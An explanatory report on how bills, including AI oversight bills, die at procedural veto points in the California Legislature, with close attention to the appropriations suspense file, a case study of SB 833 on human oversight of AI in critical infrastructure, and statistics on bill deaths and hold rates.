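# Where AI safety legislation dies and why: procedural veto points

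## What is a veto point, and where can a bill be stopped?

Of the 2,403 bills that died in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, only 25 died because a majority of lawmakers voted "no", according to a count by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters from its bill-tracking database, Digital Democracy. Most of the others died because a committee, a chair or a leader blocked them, and the public record seldom includes a reason.

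A veto point is any stage at which someone can stop a bill. Most legislatures have several in a row. Supporters have to get a bill through all of them, so opponents need to win at only one. If opponents win, existing law stays in place. For much of AI, that means general laws, such as those on discrimination or consumer fraud, and few duties written specifically for AI.

An AI oversight bill would change that by placing duties, limits or outside checks on those who build or use AI systems. Five kinds recur:

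- Frontier-model safety bills put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.
- Automated-decision bills cover automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan.
- Chatbot bills set rules for products that hold conversations with the public, often with children in mind.
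- Auditing bills bring in outside examiners to check AI systems, or set standards for the examiners.
- Workplace bills limit how employers use software to watch, manage, discipline or fire people.

One bill can belong to several kinds at once, and this can add to the number of committees it has to face.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

Suppose a member of the California Assembly, the lower house, introduces a bill requiring any company that screens job applicants with AI to pay an outside auditor to test the system for bias. A state agency would review the audits. LRI History's *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2026), an outline from a legislative-research firm, lists eleven steps between the first proposal and a possible veto override. The bill could stop at nearly any of them.

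The hiring bill goes first to the Assembly's Rules Committee, which assigns bills to other committees. The Assembly's rules are ambiguous about whether the Rules Committee has to act. In *AR 1* (2025), the bill-tracking site GovBuddy's copy of the 2025–26 rules, one rule provides that each new bill "shall" go to a standing committee, and another that the Rules Committee "may" refer it. CalMatters found that some bills are never assigned. Some of these are empty placeholders, which the Rules Committee cannot refer until the author adds substance. Forty-one members, a majority of the whole Assembly, can vote to send a bill to a different committee. The Rules Committee does not have to give the public a roll call on referrals, so an outsider can see where the hiring bill went but not who wanted it there.

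The Rules Committee may also require a bill to pass a second committee that covers its subject. The hiring bill plausibly falls under both the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the Labor and Employment Committee. If it goes to both, it has one more veto point than a bill on a single subject.

At the policy committee the first hurdle is getting a hearing at all. Under the California Assembly's *2025–2026 Committee Rules* for Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee may set a bill for any available date "at its discretion". Assembly committees used to hear nearly any bill whose author wanted a hearing; Kousser (2010), in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule*, even described the hearing as a guarantee in the rules of both houses. That changed at the start of the 2019–20 session, when the Assembly gave its chairs an explicit choice. KQED's *How Powerful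 Lawmakers Are Killing California Bills* recounts what followed: chairs shelved bills on school funding, gas-powered cars and gun storage, all by Democrats, by never scheduling them. Shirley Weber, the author of the school-funding bill, called it "a one-person decision". (Senate chairs, by custom, already decided for themselves.)

Once the chair sets a date, the committee publishes a written analysis, meets in public and votes by roll call. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* lists four possible results: the committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, place it on the suspense file or vote it down. To pass, the hiring bill needs a majority of the committee's entire membership, so it fails on a tie, and an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote.

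The bill then goes to the Appropriations Committee, the fiscal committee in each house, because the agency's review of the audits would cost the state money. If the estimated cost is above a fairly low threshold, the committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills that it will decide together on one day. The public can watch the announcement of the results, but according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, chairs typically give no public explanation of why some bills advance and others do not.

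On the floor, the bill needs 41 of 80 votes, or two-thirds if it raises a tax or contains an urgency clause that would put it into force at once. These votes are public, but a bill that reaches the floor may never get one. Nieves (2026) reported in *Bid to expand CARB's regulatory authority dies in Assembly* that AB 1777, a bill on emissions from trucks and trains, died in May 2026. The bill's author said Speaker Robert Rivas had refused a request to bring it up. Former Assembly member Mike Gatto told CalMatters that some earlier speakers made authors prove beforehand that they had the votes, partly to spare everyone a public defeat.

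The Senate then repeats the process under its own leaders and chairs, with referral, a policy committee, Appropriations, and a floor vote that requires 21 of 40 members. If the Senate amends the bill, the Assembly must vote again on whether to accept the changes, which is called a concurrence vote. If that vote fails, a conference committee from both houses can try to write a version that both will pass. Assembly members may not take part in a conference meeting that is closed to the public. Except on budget legislation, the Assembly's rules also bar the conferees from approving a substantial policy change that an Assembly policy committee has defeated in the same session.

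Last, the governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does. The governor is easier for the public to identify than anyone else who could have stopped the hiring bill. Counting the governor's desk, the bill has by then faced at least nine veto points, or ten if the Senate amended it.

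### Stages, players and gatekeepers

The political scientist Ellen Immergut used veto points to explain why doctors were more successful in opposing national health insurance in some countries than in others. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) compared Switzerland, France and Sweden, where leading private doctors all objected. Sweden's doctors had the strongest position on paper, since they were few relative to the population and well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association, yet they were the least successful. Swiss politicians had still not managed to enact national health insurance by 1970. A law had to take a different route in each country. Swiss opponents could force a referendum on a measure that parliament had already approved, whereas the Swedish government had a dependable majority at every later stage. Immergut concluded that the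 power to block lay in the political system and not in the profession.

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. The term comes from George Tsebelis, whose *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) gives the United States as an example. The House, the Senate and the President all have to agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the President. Immergut's *Political Institutions* (2010) treats veto points and institutional veto players as much the same thing from a different angle, and adds that a veto point stops a bill only if the bill's opponents use it.

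The governor's desk is a veto point, and the governor is a veto player. When a governor who favors AI regulation replaces one who dislikes it, the hiring bill's chances improve because the veto player has changed, even though the veto point keeps the same rules, including the two-thirds override.

Most of the blocking in the hiring bill's path would come from negative agenda control, the power to keep a bill from ever coming to a vote, rather than from a veto. Cox and McCubbins list some of the ways to use this power in *Setting the Agenda*, a study of the US House of Representatives: a chair refuses to schedule a hearing, a committee declines to report the bill, or the speaker delays it. The power is attractive because bills are hard to pass and easy to kill, as Kistner and Shor (2025) point out in *Opening the Gates*. A committee, chair or leader who holds it at one stage is called a gatekeeper,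 a term that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast already treated as standard in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987).

A chair who can refuse hearings is always a gatekeeper, and is a veto player to the extent that nobody is able or willing to overrule the refusal. On a strict reading, the chair is perhaps not a veto player, because a determined majority of the house could overrule the chair, whose agreement is then not necessary. Cox and McCubbins answer that such appeals take so much time and effort that the delay usually works. *Stalemate in the States*, which covers many state legislatures from 1995 to 2014, supports them. Policy changed less where the rules provided for negative agenda control, much as if the state had one more veto player.

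### The ways a bill dies

The California Assembly Rules Committee's official chart of the legislative process includes "held in committee" and "passage refused" among the ways a bill can be stopped, but there are others.

| How the bill ends | Who stops it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Never referred | The rules committee | An introduction and no assignment |
| Never heard | Usually the committee chair | An assignment and no hearing |
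| Held in committee | The committee, most often Appropriations | That the bill did not advance, seldom why |
| Withdrawn | The author, sometimes under pressure | The withdrawal, without a committee vote |
| Not taken up on the floor | A leader or the author | A place on the floor agenda and no vote |
| Voted down | Members of a committee or house | A roll call with names |
| Vetoed | The governor | The veto |
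| Lapsed | Nobody in particular | A missed deadline or the end of the session |

Holding a bill in committee means keeping it there without voting it down, which usually ends it for the session. The categories overlap. A bill that never gets a hearing formally dies when it misses a deadline, and so does one that a speaker leaves on the floor agenda. Many bills that were blocked earlier are therefore legally "lapsed," so the label is most useful for those that simply ran out of time. Withdrawal is the hardest of the eight categories to interpret. CalMatters reports that authors sometimes withdraw their own bills because they have learned privately that the bills will not pass. The record makes these withdrawals look voluntary and doesn't show who forced them.

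Whether a stalled bill can be revived also depends on the year. California's sessions last two years, and a two-year bill is one that its author carries over from the first year to the second. It then has to pass its first house by January 31. When Reggie Jones-Sawyer, as chair of the Assembly's public safety committee, declined to hear the gun-storage bill in 2019, he said he wanted to give its supporters time to improve it and come back the next year. A bill that stalls in an odd-numbered year may therefore only be delayed. If it stalls at the end of an even-numbered year, it can't be carried over, and its supporters have to start again with a new bill.

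### Survival in a weakened form

A gatekeeper can give a bill's opponents most of what they want by weakening the bill instead of killing it. Suppose the Appropriations chair lets the hiring bill go forward on condition that companies may audit themselves. The bill then passes both houses, the governor signs it, and it counts as a success in a tally of bills, even though it has lost the outside check that was its purpose. Survival in a weakened form is therefore a separate outcome from both death and passage intact.

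Kousser writes that bills coming off the suspense file often carry amendments that the majority party's leaders have dictated, and that the committee sees these as a finished package in a motion to pass the bill "as amended". Cox and McCubbins likewise write that delay can force changes to a bill or kill it outright.

Some evidence from outside the United States suggests that veto points can work mainly in this way. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, cites Giuliano Bonoli's research on pension reform in Europe. Reform succeeded in every country Bonoli studied, but governments that faced more veto points made more concessions. Ganghof is wary of relying too heavily on this research because Britain's government, which faced little institutional resistance, also seems to have made significant concessions. Bonoli could fit that case to the theory only by treating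 the British executive as several players.

Weakened bills are also harder to count than bills that fail. Amendments can fix drafting mistakes, cut needless costs and win over doubtful members, and a bill's author may welcome some of them. To tell whether amendments repaired a bill or gutted it, someone has to compare the final text with the original and check which duties are missing, who no longer has to comply, and who, if anyone, can still enforce what remains.

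## How does California's suspense file work?

Roughly 80 percent of California bills go to an appropriations committee after they pass a policy committee, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a column by the Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli. The costlier ones go onto the committee's suspense file, and a bill that survives the file in its first house usually faces the other house's file later.

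### From the cost estimate to suspense day

Committee staff first estimate what the bill would cost the state. Much of the estimate comes from the agencies that would carry out the bill, most of which answer to the governor. The governor's budget office, the Department of Finance, can also give its view. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* entitle the department and members of the public to testify before the committee votes to put a bill on the file. Ryan Sabalow's CalMatters article *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* reports that some Democrats accused Governor Gavin Newsom's administration in 2024 of inflating costs to kill health care bills. The administration insisted that its figures were accurate.

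Under the Senate's rules and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules*, the Assembly has one suspense file threshold for every fund, and the Senate has two. Some descriptions give $50,000 for the Senate and $150,000 for the Assembly, while others say the amount depends on which fund pays.

| Committee | Cost to the General Fund | Cost to special funds | Other bills that go on the file |
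|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Appropriations | $50,000 or more | $150,000 or more | Pilot projects that would reach the threshold if they ran statewide |
| Assembly Appropriations | $150,000 or more | $150,000 or more | Bills mainly meant to create a task force, commission, work group, pilot project, report or study |

The General Fund is the state's main account, and special funds hold money for particular purposes. The Senate also applies its $50,000 threshold to private funds. The thresholds apply to a bill's cost in any single fiscal year. A bill that would cost the General Fund $100,000 a year therefore goes on the Senate's file but generally not on the Assembly's. The Senate ignores offsetting revenue, so a bill can go on the file even if new fees would cover its whole cost.

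Before the committee puts a bill on the file, the bill's author may present it at a regular hearing, where discussion is supposed to stick to cost. Many authors now waive the presentation. Micheli (2026) recalls in *Public Testimony and the Suspense Files* that when he began lobbying, authors presented even bills that were obviously headed for the file, and some hearings lasted most of the day. In April 2025, the Senate committee moved 33 bills to the file in 24 minutes, and the Assembly committee moved 82 in under two minutes.

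The vote to place a bill on the suspense file is routine. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) for August 3 repeatedly lists bills as "Placed on suspense file (7/0)". Under the Assembly's rules, its committee moves bills to the file "without prejudice", meaning the vote implies no judgment on the bill.

A bill placed on the file in early April may wait six weeks for a decision, while the bills the Senate committee added on August 3, 2026, got one ten days later. During the wait, advocates talk privately with the committee's staff and members, above all the chair. CalMatters reports that lawmakers decide the results in secret beforehand and rapidly announce them at the public hearings.

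Each committee announces its results on one "suspense day" in May for bills from its own house and another in August for bills from the other house. On August 13, 2026, the Assembly committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, went through a file of 293 Senate bills in alphabetical order by author. The committee takes no testimony at this hearing, and authors do not have to attend.

### What happens to the bills

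The committee can send a bill toward the floor unchanged ("Do pass") or with changes from the author or the committee ("Do pass as amended"). It can also hold the bill, which the Assembly lists as "Hold in committee" and the Senate as "Held in Committee and under submission". Under the Senate's rules, only further action by the committee or the full Senate can move a held bill to the floor, so a majority of senators could in principle rescue one.

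In the first year of a session, a bill on the suspense file can also become a two-year bill. *A Look at Recent Suspense File Actions* (Micheli, 2023) explains that two-year bills and held bills both stop for the year, but only a two-year bill can come up again in the next one. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's results for May 23, 2025 (*Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File*, 2025) list AB 405, on the fashion industry's environmental impact, as a "Two-year bill" and AB 510, on peer review in health care, as "Hold in committee". The two-year label is fairly new, and anyone calculating a hold rate has to decide whether to count these bills as held.

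Bills that cost the state little can avoid the file. Senate Rule 28.8 lets the committee chair send a bill to the Senate floor without a hearing if the chair finds that it has no significant fiscal impact. Bills that took this route on August 3, 2026, included AB 1267, on marriage by minors, and AB 1821, on how quickly agencies must answer requests for public records. Making this finding gives the chair some say over which borderline bills face suspense day. The Assembly has no Rule 28.8, but its committee puts uncontroversial bills without significant costs on a consent calendar, and any member can take a bill off it.

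Bills that pass get a recorded vote, but held bills do not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) for August 13 list AB 1405, on auditors of AI systems, as "Do pass (5/2)" and AB 412, on copyrighted material in AI training data, as "Held in Committee and under submission", with no tally. The committee even revised one recorded vote, approving AB 713, on student employment, by 5–2 and then, after reconsidering, by 7–0.

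The Assembly's printed list has no vote tallies for any bill, so the difference between how bills are passed and how they are held appears only in the hearing. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, shows that the committee took a motion and a second on the first bill to pass and reused them for every later bill that passed. Each bill that passed went out on a named roll call, such as "a B roll call" or "with Republicans not voting". On SB 601, a water quality bill, the committee heard only the words "hold in committee" before moving to the next bill.

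The last recorded committee vote on a held bill is therefore often the vote that placed it on the suspense file. For AB 412, that vote was 7–0. The bill's record shows that every voting member supported this routine step, but not who decided to hold the bill.

### Why the file exists, and the case against it

Accounts of the suspense file agree more on its purpose than on when it began. Sabalow calls the policy "decades-old" but doesn't say what year it began. According to the California State Archives' *Inventory of the California State Assembly Appropriations Committee Records*, the Assembly sent fiscal bills to a Ways and Means Committee until January 1995, when it created the present Appropriations Committee. That date does not show when either house began using a suspense file.

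The stated aim of the suspense file is to decide on all the costly bills at one time, once the committee has heard them all (Micheli 2024, *CA Legislative Explainer*). If a committee approved expensive bills week by week, early ones could use up money that members would rather have spent on later ones. Mike Gatto, a former Assembly Appropriations chair, told Sabalow that the job was to do a cost-benefit analysis for the state and make sure it spent no more than it had. Lorena Gonzalez, another former chair, rejected the charge of secrecy, arguing that anyone can read the committee's estimates and analyses and weigh in.

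Corey Jackson, a Democratic Assembly member whose child tax credit bill died in the suspense file, called the process "non-democratic" and "corrupt". Asked who had killed the bill, Jackson said that in many cases "you don't know". According to CalMatters, the file lets lawmakers kill controversial bills quietly and please powerful interests.

The budget argument is a good reason to decide on many bills at once, but a much weaker reason to omit the explanations and votes. A committee could compare all the costly bills on one day and still take a roll-call vote on each bill it held and give a one-sentence reason. Gonzalez is right that the public can read the analyses, but staff write them before the decision, so a bill's author cannot learn from them which of several possible objections was decisive.

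The August 2026 hearing opened with some general reasons for holding bills, apparently given by Wicks (the transcript doesn't reliably identify speakers). The reasons were that some bills duplicate current law and others would take money from things the members consider more urgent. Nobody said which reason applied to which bill.

### Amendments that change policy

Some of the changes announced on suspense day are what one would expect from a fiscal committee. *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), the Assembly Appropriations Committee's list of results for August 13, shows that the committee cut a research bond in SB 895 to $5 billion and removed a section of SB 905, on electricity, to reduce the workload of the state's utility regulator.

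Other changes on the same list are mainly about policy:

- SB 1009 would have changed the legal standard for detaining juveniles. The committee restored the existing standard and added some considerations for officials to weigh before removing a child from a parent's custody.
- SB 1130 covers wearable devices that record other people. The committee limited the manufacturers' liability, added exceptions for accessibility and employment, and changed the definition of "capture".
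- SB 1365 is about price gouging. The committee took out the provisions related to the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law.

These amendments might save some money, for example by reducing court cases. But they also decide when the state can detain a child and whom people can hold liable, which are questions for a policy committee. The public got a one-line description of each change, and some descriptions ended with phrases like "among other changes". The public could not testify before the committee acted.

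Under the Assembly Appropriations Committee's rules, if a bill's author offers amendments that make major policy changes, the chair may send the bill to the Rules Committee so that a policy committee can look at it again. The rules have no such provision for amendments that the Appropriations Committee writes itself. It can still choose to send a bill back, as it did on August 13 with SB 813, on AI standards.

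### SB 833: from unanimous votes to a hold

SB 833, by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, went through both houses' suspense files, and the two committees treated it very differently. McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a one-sentence statement of intent and added the substance in March. It required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure, such as energy, transportation and emergency services, to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve any action a system proposed before it took effect. It also required the agencies to assess their systems every year and the state's Department of Technology to provide training.

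The Senate's Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 12–0. The Department of Technology then estimated its ongoing costs at about $933,000, nearly 19 times the Senate's threshold, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*, a page that collects the bill's texts, analyses and votes. Costs to other agencies were unknown. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on May 5 and released it without amendments on May 23, by a vote of 6–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on June 3. Until then, the Senate's analyses had listed two supporters, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, and no opponents.

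Opposition came after McNerney widened the bill. In July 2025 he added a system for reporting AI incidents, with deadlines from four hours to 14 days. It applied to state agencies and to any other entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis, lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Technology Industry Association of California as opponents. The California Bankers Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. TechNet led the industry in arguing that the reports would put confidential data at risk and that the deadlines would distract companies from fixing the problem.

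McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system. He also agreed that an agency could review a system's actions periodically if approving each one in advance would be too disruptive. According to the analysis, the industry's main concern appeared to be resolved, and the Privacy Committee passed the bill 15–0.

The estimated costs had grown by the time the bill reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025), the fiscal analysis, gives these figures:

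| Agency | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Office of Emergency Services | $4.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Department of Forestry and Fire Protection | Unknown | Unknown |

The fire department said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not say what that cost. Staff thought the total across all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. The Senate and Assembly estimates cover different versions of the bill, so the increase does not by itself show that anyone padded the numbers.

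The committee put SB 833 on its suspense file on August 20, 2025. Nine days later, on suspense day, it postponed the hearing. SB 833 became a two-year bill in practice, although its history doesn't use that label. In February 2026 McNerney introduced SB 1011, which would require human oversight of AI in electrical and gas infrastructure. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described it as a second try. SB 833 stayed on the file until August 13, 2026, when the committee held it, although no legislator had voted against passing it at any stage.

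Cost is a plausible explanation, given the estimates. Duplication is another, since Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, had pointed out that only the human oversight requirement went beyond Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI. Industry pressure is harder to assess because CalMatters still lists all five business groups as opponents but gives no dates, so their opposition may apply to an earlier version that included incident reporting.

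The bill also contained a deadline that had already passed. Its last version, from July 2025, required agencies to have human oversight in place by July 1, 2026, six weeks before the committee held the bill. The committee could easily have changed the date, since it delayed the start of several other bills the same afternoon.

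## How many bills die without ever losing a vote?

SB 833 never lost a vote, and neither did about 98 percent of the bills that died in the California Legislature in 2023 and 2024. CalMatters sorted all 2,403 of those bills by how they ended:

| How the bill ended | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held on a suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
| Never given a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| Withdrawn by the author | 364 | 15% |
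| Stalled after at least one hearing | 274 | 11% |
| Failed because most members did not vote | 27 | 1% |
| Voted down | 25 | 1% |

The last two rows, which total 52 bills, or 2 percent, both describe bills that lost a vote, since an abstention has the same effect as a "no". In 2024, a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements in legislative negotiations failed in the Assembly's elections committee. Only one Democrat voted against it, but five others did not vote (CalMatters 2024). State senator Tom Umberg told CBS News that abstaining is sometimes a polite way to vote no and sometimes a way to kill a bill without taking a recorded stance.

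Republicans, who are a small minority in both houses, wrote 23 of the 25 bills that members voted down and 14 of the 27 that failed because members abstained. Democrats cast "no" votes less than 0.5 percent of the time in 2024, so a Democrat's bill that gets a vote will almost certainly pass. Defeats on the floor are especially rare. Micheli (2025), in *Disposition of California Assembly Bills*, found that the Assembly refused to pass only one of its own bills in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025, not counting bills that got a second chance. The average since 2009 is about six a year.

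### What the count cannot show

CalMatters took its data from the state's legislative website, which records each bill's introduction and every time a committee or full house considers it. Because so many bills officially die by missing a deadline, the data are good evidence of where a bill stopped but not of why it stopped there.

AB 2646, by Republican Assembly member Tri Ta, would have restored some police powers over solicitation. Someone pulled it before its first policy hearing, and the Speaker's office declined to say why. Ta said the bill would "be killed without being granted a hearing". A bill like this could reasonably count as withdrawn or as never heard, so the split between those two rows is less exact than it looks.

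The count also doesn't show how many of these bills would have passed if members had voted on them. Some only make a political statement, and others duplicate existing law. When a chair shelves a bill that would have failed anyway, the outcome doesn't change. The 2,351 bills that died without losing a vote are therefore an upper limit on the number that gatekeepers blocked against the wishes of a majority, and the true number could be much lower.

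Finally, this is a count of bills, and one proposal can produce several. AB 1564 would have protected confidential conversations between public employees and their union representatives. Earlier versions had failed six times, according to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026). RCRC, an association of rural counties, opposed AB 1564. The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill in May 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in August.

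### How many bills become law?

The legislature sent Governor Newsom 2,252 bills in the 2023–24 session. He vetoed 345, almost 14 times as many as the legislature voted down, and 1,907 became law. The veto total combines 156 from 2023, listed in Micheli's *California Bills* (2025), with 189 from 2024, reported by CalMatters. CalMatters compares only the 2024 vetoes with the two-year total of bills.

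The two sources otherwise fit together exactly. The 2,403 dead bills, the 2,252 that reached the governor and 166 placeholders for budget negotiations add up to 4,821, the number of bills that Micheli lists as introduced. Without the placeholders, the session looks like this:

| Outcome | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the legislature | 2,403 | 52% |
| Vetoed | 345 | 7% |
| Became law | 1,907 | 41% |

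Counting only the 2024 vetoes would put the share of bills that became law at 44 percent, which is too high. The suspense files alone stopped 22 percent of these bills, three times as many as the governor vetoed.

Percentages for a single year are misleading, so whole sessions are safer to use. Bills that reached the governor in 2024 equaled 56 percent of the bills introduced that year, but the figure for 2025 was 38 percent. The main reason for the difference is that a two-year bill counts as introduced in the first year and as sent to the governor in the second.

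About 44 percent of all bills in the 2025–26 session, including placeholders, seem to have become law, compared with 40 percent on the same basis in the session before. Newsom signed 794 in 2025, and Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) gives 1,040 approvals and 120 vetoes, apparently for 2026 alone. Members introduced 2,397 bills in the first year and nearly 1,800 in the second, according to the Senate Appropriations chair in a CalMatters transcript. One possible reason for the increase is that legislative leaders had lowered the limit on bills each member could introduce over two years, from 50 to 35 in the Assembly and from 40 to 35 in the Senate, which may have led members to drop their weakest ideas.

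### Hold rates since 2021

More bills die on the suspense file than from any other cause, and the share of bills held there varies widely. This table counts two-year bills as held because some tallies do not separate the two.

| Hearing | Senate committee | Assembly committee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 57 of 357 (16%) | 166 of 537 (31%) | 25% |
| May 2022 | — | — | About 22% |
| May 2023 | 90 of 416 (22%) | — | — |
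| September 2023 | 28% of 483 | 22.5% of 276 | 26% |
| May 2024 | 87 of 341 (26%) | 233 (about 35%) | About 32% |
| August 2024 | 180 of 515 (35%) | 95 of 315 (30%) | 33% |
| May 2025 | 125 of 432 (29%) | 231 of 666 (35%) | 32% |
| May 2026 | 90 of 332 (27%) | 169 of 637 (27%) | 27% |
| August 2026 | 149 of 561 (27%) | 80 of 293 (27%) | 27% |

Many of the earlier figures come from Micheli. *Update on California Legislative Statistics* (Micheli, 2021) covers May 2021, and *A Closer Look at the Appropriations Committees' Suspense File Outcomes* (Micheli, 2023) covers the Senate in May 2023. Micheli also tallied the September 2023 hearings. *California Legislative House of Origin Suspense File Details* (Micheli, 2025) covers May 2025, when Micheli says the Assembly's rate was basically the same as a year earlier. LAist reported the combined figure for May 2022, and *Belt-Tightening California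 Lawmakers Kill Hundreds of Bills in Fiscal Committees* (Gillmore, 2024) covers August 2024.

These averages combine very different rates for the two parties. In May 2025 the Assembly committee stopped 52 percent of Republican bills and 32 percent of Democratic ones. Democrats wrote 579 of the 666 bills, so the overall rate is close to theirs.

### Do deficits raise the hold rate?

Budget deficits probably increase the share of bills that die in California's appropriations committees, though by less than the chairs' comments might suggest. In the spring hearings of 2021 and 2022, when the state had large surpluses, the Assembly and Senate committees together stopped 22 to 25 percent of the bills on their suspense files. In 2024 and 2025, when it had deficits, they stopped about a third. CalMatters attributed the August 2024 results partly to the "budget crunch", and Mountain View Voice's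 *CA lawmakers halt hundreds of bills with new spending as deficits loom* (2025) links the May 2025 results to an expected $12 billion deficit. Buffy Wicks, the Assembly committee's chair, said of programs costing hundreds of millions of dollars that "it is not the year for that", according to CapRadio's *Several hundred bills die in California's opaque suspense file process* (2025).

But the share of bills held does not always track the state of the budget. In May 2024, the Senate committee held 25.5 percent of bills, in line with the average over the previous decade, according to LAist's *California's staggering budget deficit squashes hundreds of bills*, although Anna Caballero, then its chair, said the budget had a "huge impact." When Newsom presented a balanced budget in May 2026, the combined rate fell only to 27 percent. CalMatters found that lawmakers were still stopping most new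 programs that could not pay for themselves.

Caballero also said the committee had asked authors to remove the more expensive parts of their bills. If deficits led to more amendments instead of more holds, the hold rate would understate their effect. But the Senate committee amended about the same share of the bills it released in May 2024 (121 of 254, or 48 percent) as in May 2021, a surplus year (49 percent). The 2024 amendments may still have cut more spending from each bill.

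A deficit therefore seems to add about five to ten percentage points to the combined hold rate. That estimate is based on a handful of hearings, and the chairs and the limits on introducing bills changed over the same period.

### Why published totals differ

Organizations give different bill totals for the same hearings. For August 2026, *Legislative Update* (2026), from the state's association of counties (CSAC), gives 854. *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (2026), from the state's school boards association (CSBA), gives 859, and RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026) gives approximately 700. For May 2026, RCRC gives 978 and CalMatters gives 969.

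The totals of 854 and 859 differ because the unofficial suspense results from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) list 561 measures, while the committee's official results cover 566. The official results include, for example, AB 69, a bill on insurance notices that is not on the unofficial list. The 229 bills that the committees held in August are 27 percent of either 854 or 859, but 33 percent of the lowest total, 700.

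The committees' lists are the best source because anyone can check the count bill by bill. Counting from the hearing is harder. According to a CalMatters transcript, Sabrina Cervantes, who became the Senate committee's chair in 2026, announced at the August hearing that any bill she did not mention was held. A listener would have needed the agenda to know which bills those were.

### What a hold rate leaves out

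A hold rate covers only the bills that reached the suspense file. In 2023, members introduced 2,661 bills, and the legislature's lawyers marked about 74 percent of them as having a fiscal effect. *Looking Towards Suspense File Voting* (Micheli, 2023) reports that just over 1,100 were on the two suspense files by mid-May. Many others had already stalled in policy committees. Using the 27 percent hold rate as a new bill's chance of dying leaves out those earlier deaths and any later ones on the floor or at the governor's desk.

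Two-year bills cause a smaller error in the other direction. In 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee listed 13 Assembly bills on its suspense file as two-year bills. Eleven were back on the file in August 2026, and the committee released eight, including AB 1405, on auditors of AI systems. Counting all 13 as dead in 2025 would have been wrong for most of them. The Assembly decides some two-year bills at an extra hearing in January. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Assembly Appropriations Suspense Hearing* (2026) shows that the committee held AB 405, the fashion bill, but released AB 464, on sexual assault in prison.

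The most important complication is that many bills face the file twice. Suppose the first committee holds 27 percent of its bills and the second holds 25 percent. The second rate applies only to the bills that survived the first hearing, so the way to combine them is to multiply the survival rates:

0.73 × 0.75 ≈ 0.55

Each committee releases roughly three-quarters of its bills, so about 55 percent of those that need hearings in both get through.

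The 2026 lists make it possible to check this by following the same bills through both houses. The May list from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has 332 measures, of which the committee held 90. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee held another 56, leaving 186 of the 332, or 56 percent, that neither committee held.

The close match is partly coincidence. If each hearing had held 27 percent of its bills, the actual rate for 2026, only 53 percent would have survived both. The real figure is 56 percent because about 35 of the Senate bills released in May were not on the Assembly's August file. One was SB 1011, McNerney's second attempt to require human oversight of AI in infrastructure. These bills may have died elsewhere, or they may have cost too little to meet the Assembly's higher threshold. The 56 percent therefore includes every bill that was not held at either hearing,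 and the share that became law must be lower.

### Comparing California with other legislatures

Jeff Harden, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told CalMatters that California is not unique in killing bills by shelving them. Most bills in the US Congress also die in committee. But comparing death rates would exaggerate how much harder it is to get a proposal through Congress than through California's legislature. Members of Congress can introduce as many bills as they like, and they often introduce the same text in both houses, so one copy dies even if the other becomes law. California limits each member to 35 bills, which reduces the number with little chance of passing.

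Rules on hearings also change where bills die. Colorado entitles every bill to a hearing. Under that rule, the 668 California bills that never got one could have failed only at a later stage, and some might have passed.

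## Are AI and other technology bills held more often than the rest?

AI and other technology bills are probably not held more often than the rest. On August 13, 2026, California's two appropriations committees acted on 22 AI measures and held six of them, or 27 percent. They also held 27 percent of all the bills on their suspense files that day.

The AI figure is this report's own count, based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). Both lists give every bill a short subject label. A bill counts as an AI bill if its label names AI, a chatbot, an automated decision system, or a computer-made likeness of a person (a "digital replica" or "synthetic performer" in the labels).

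Other rules are just as defensible, and they give different rates:

| What counts as an AI measure | Measures | Held | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels that name AI itself | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Also chatbots and automated decision systems | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Also digital replicas and synthetic performers (main count) | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Also deceptive election media, workplace surveillance and job losses from technology | 25 | 6 | 24% |
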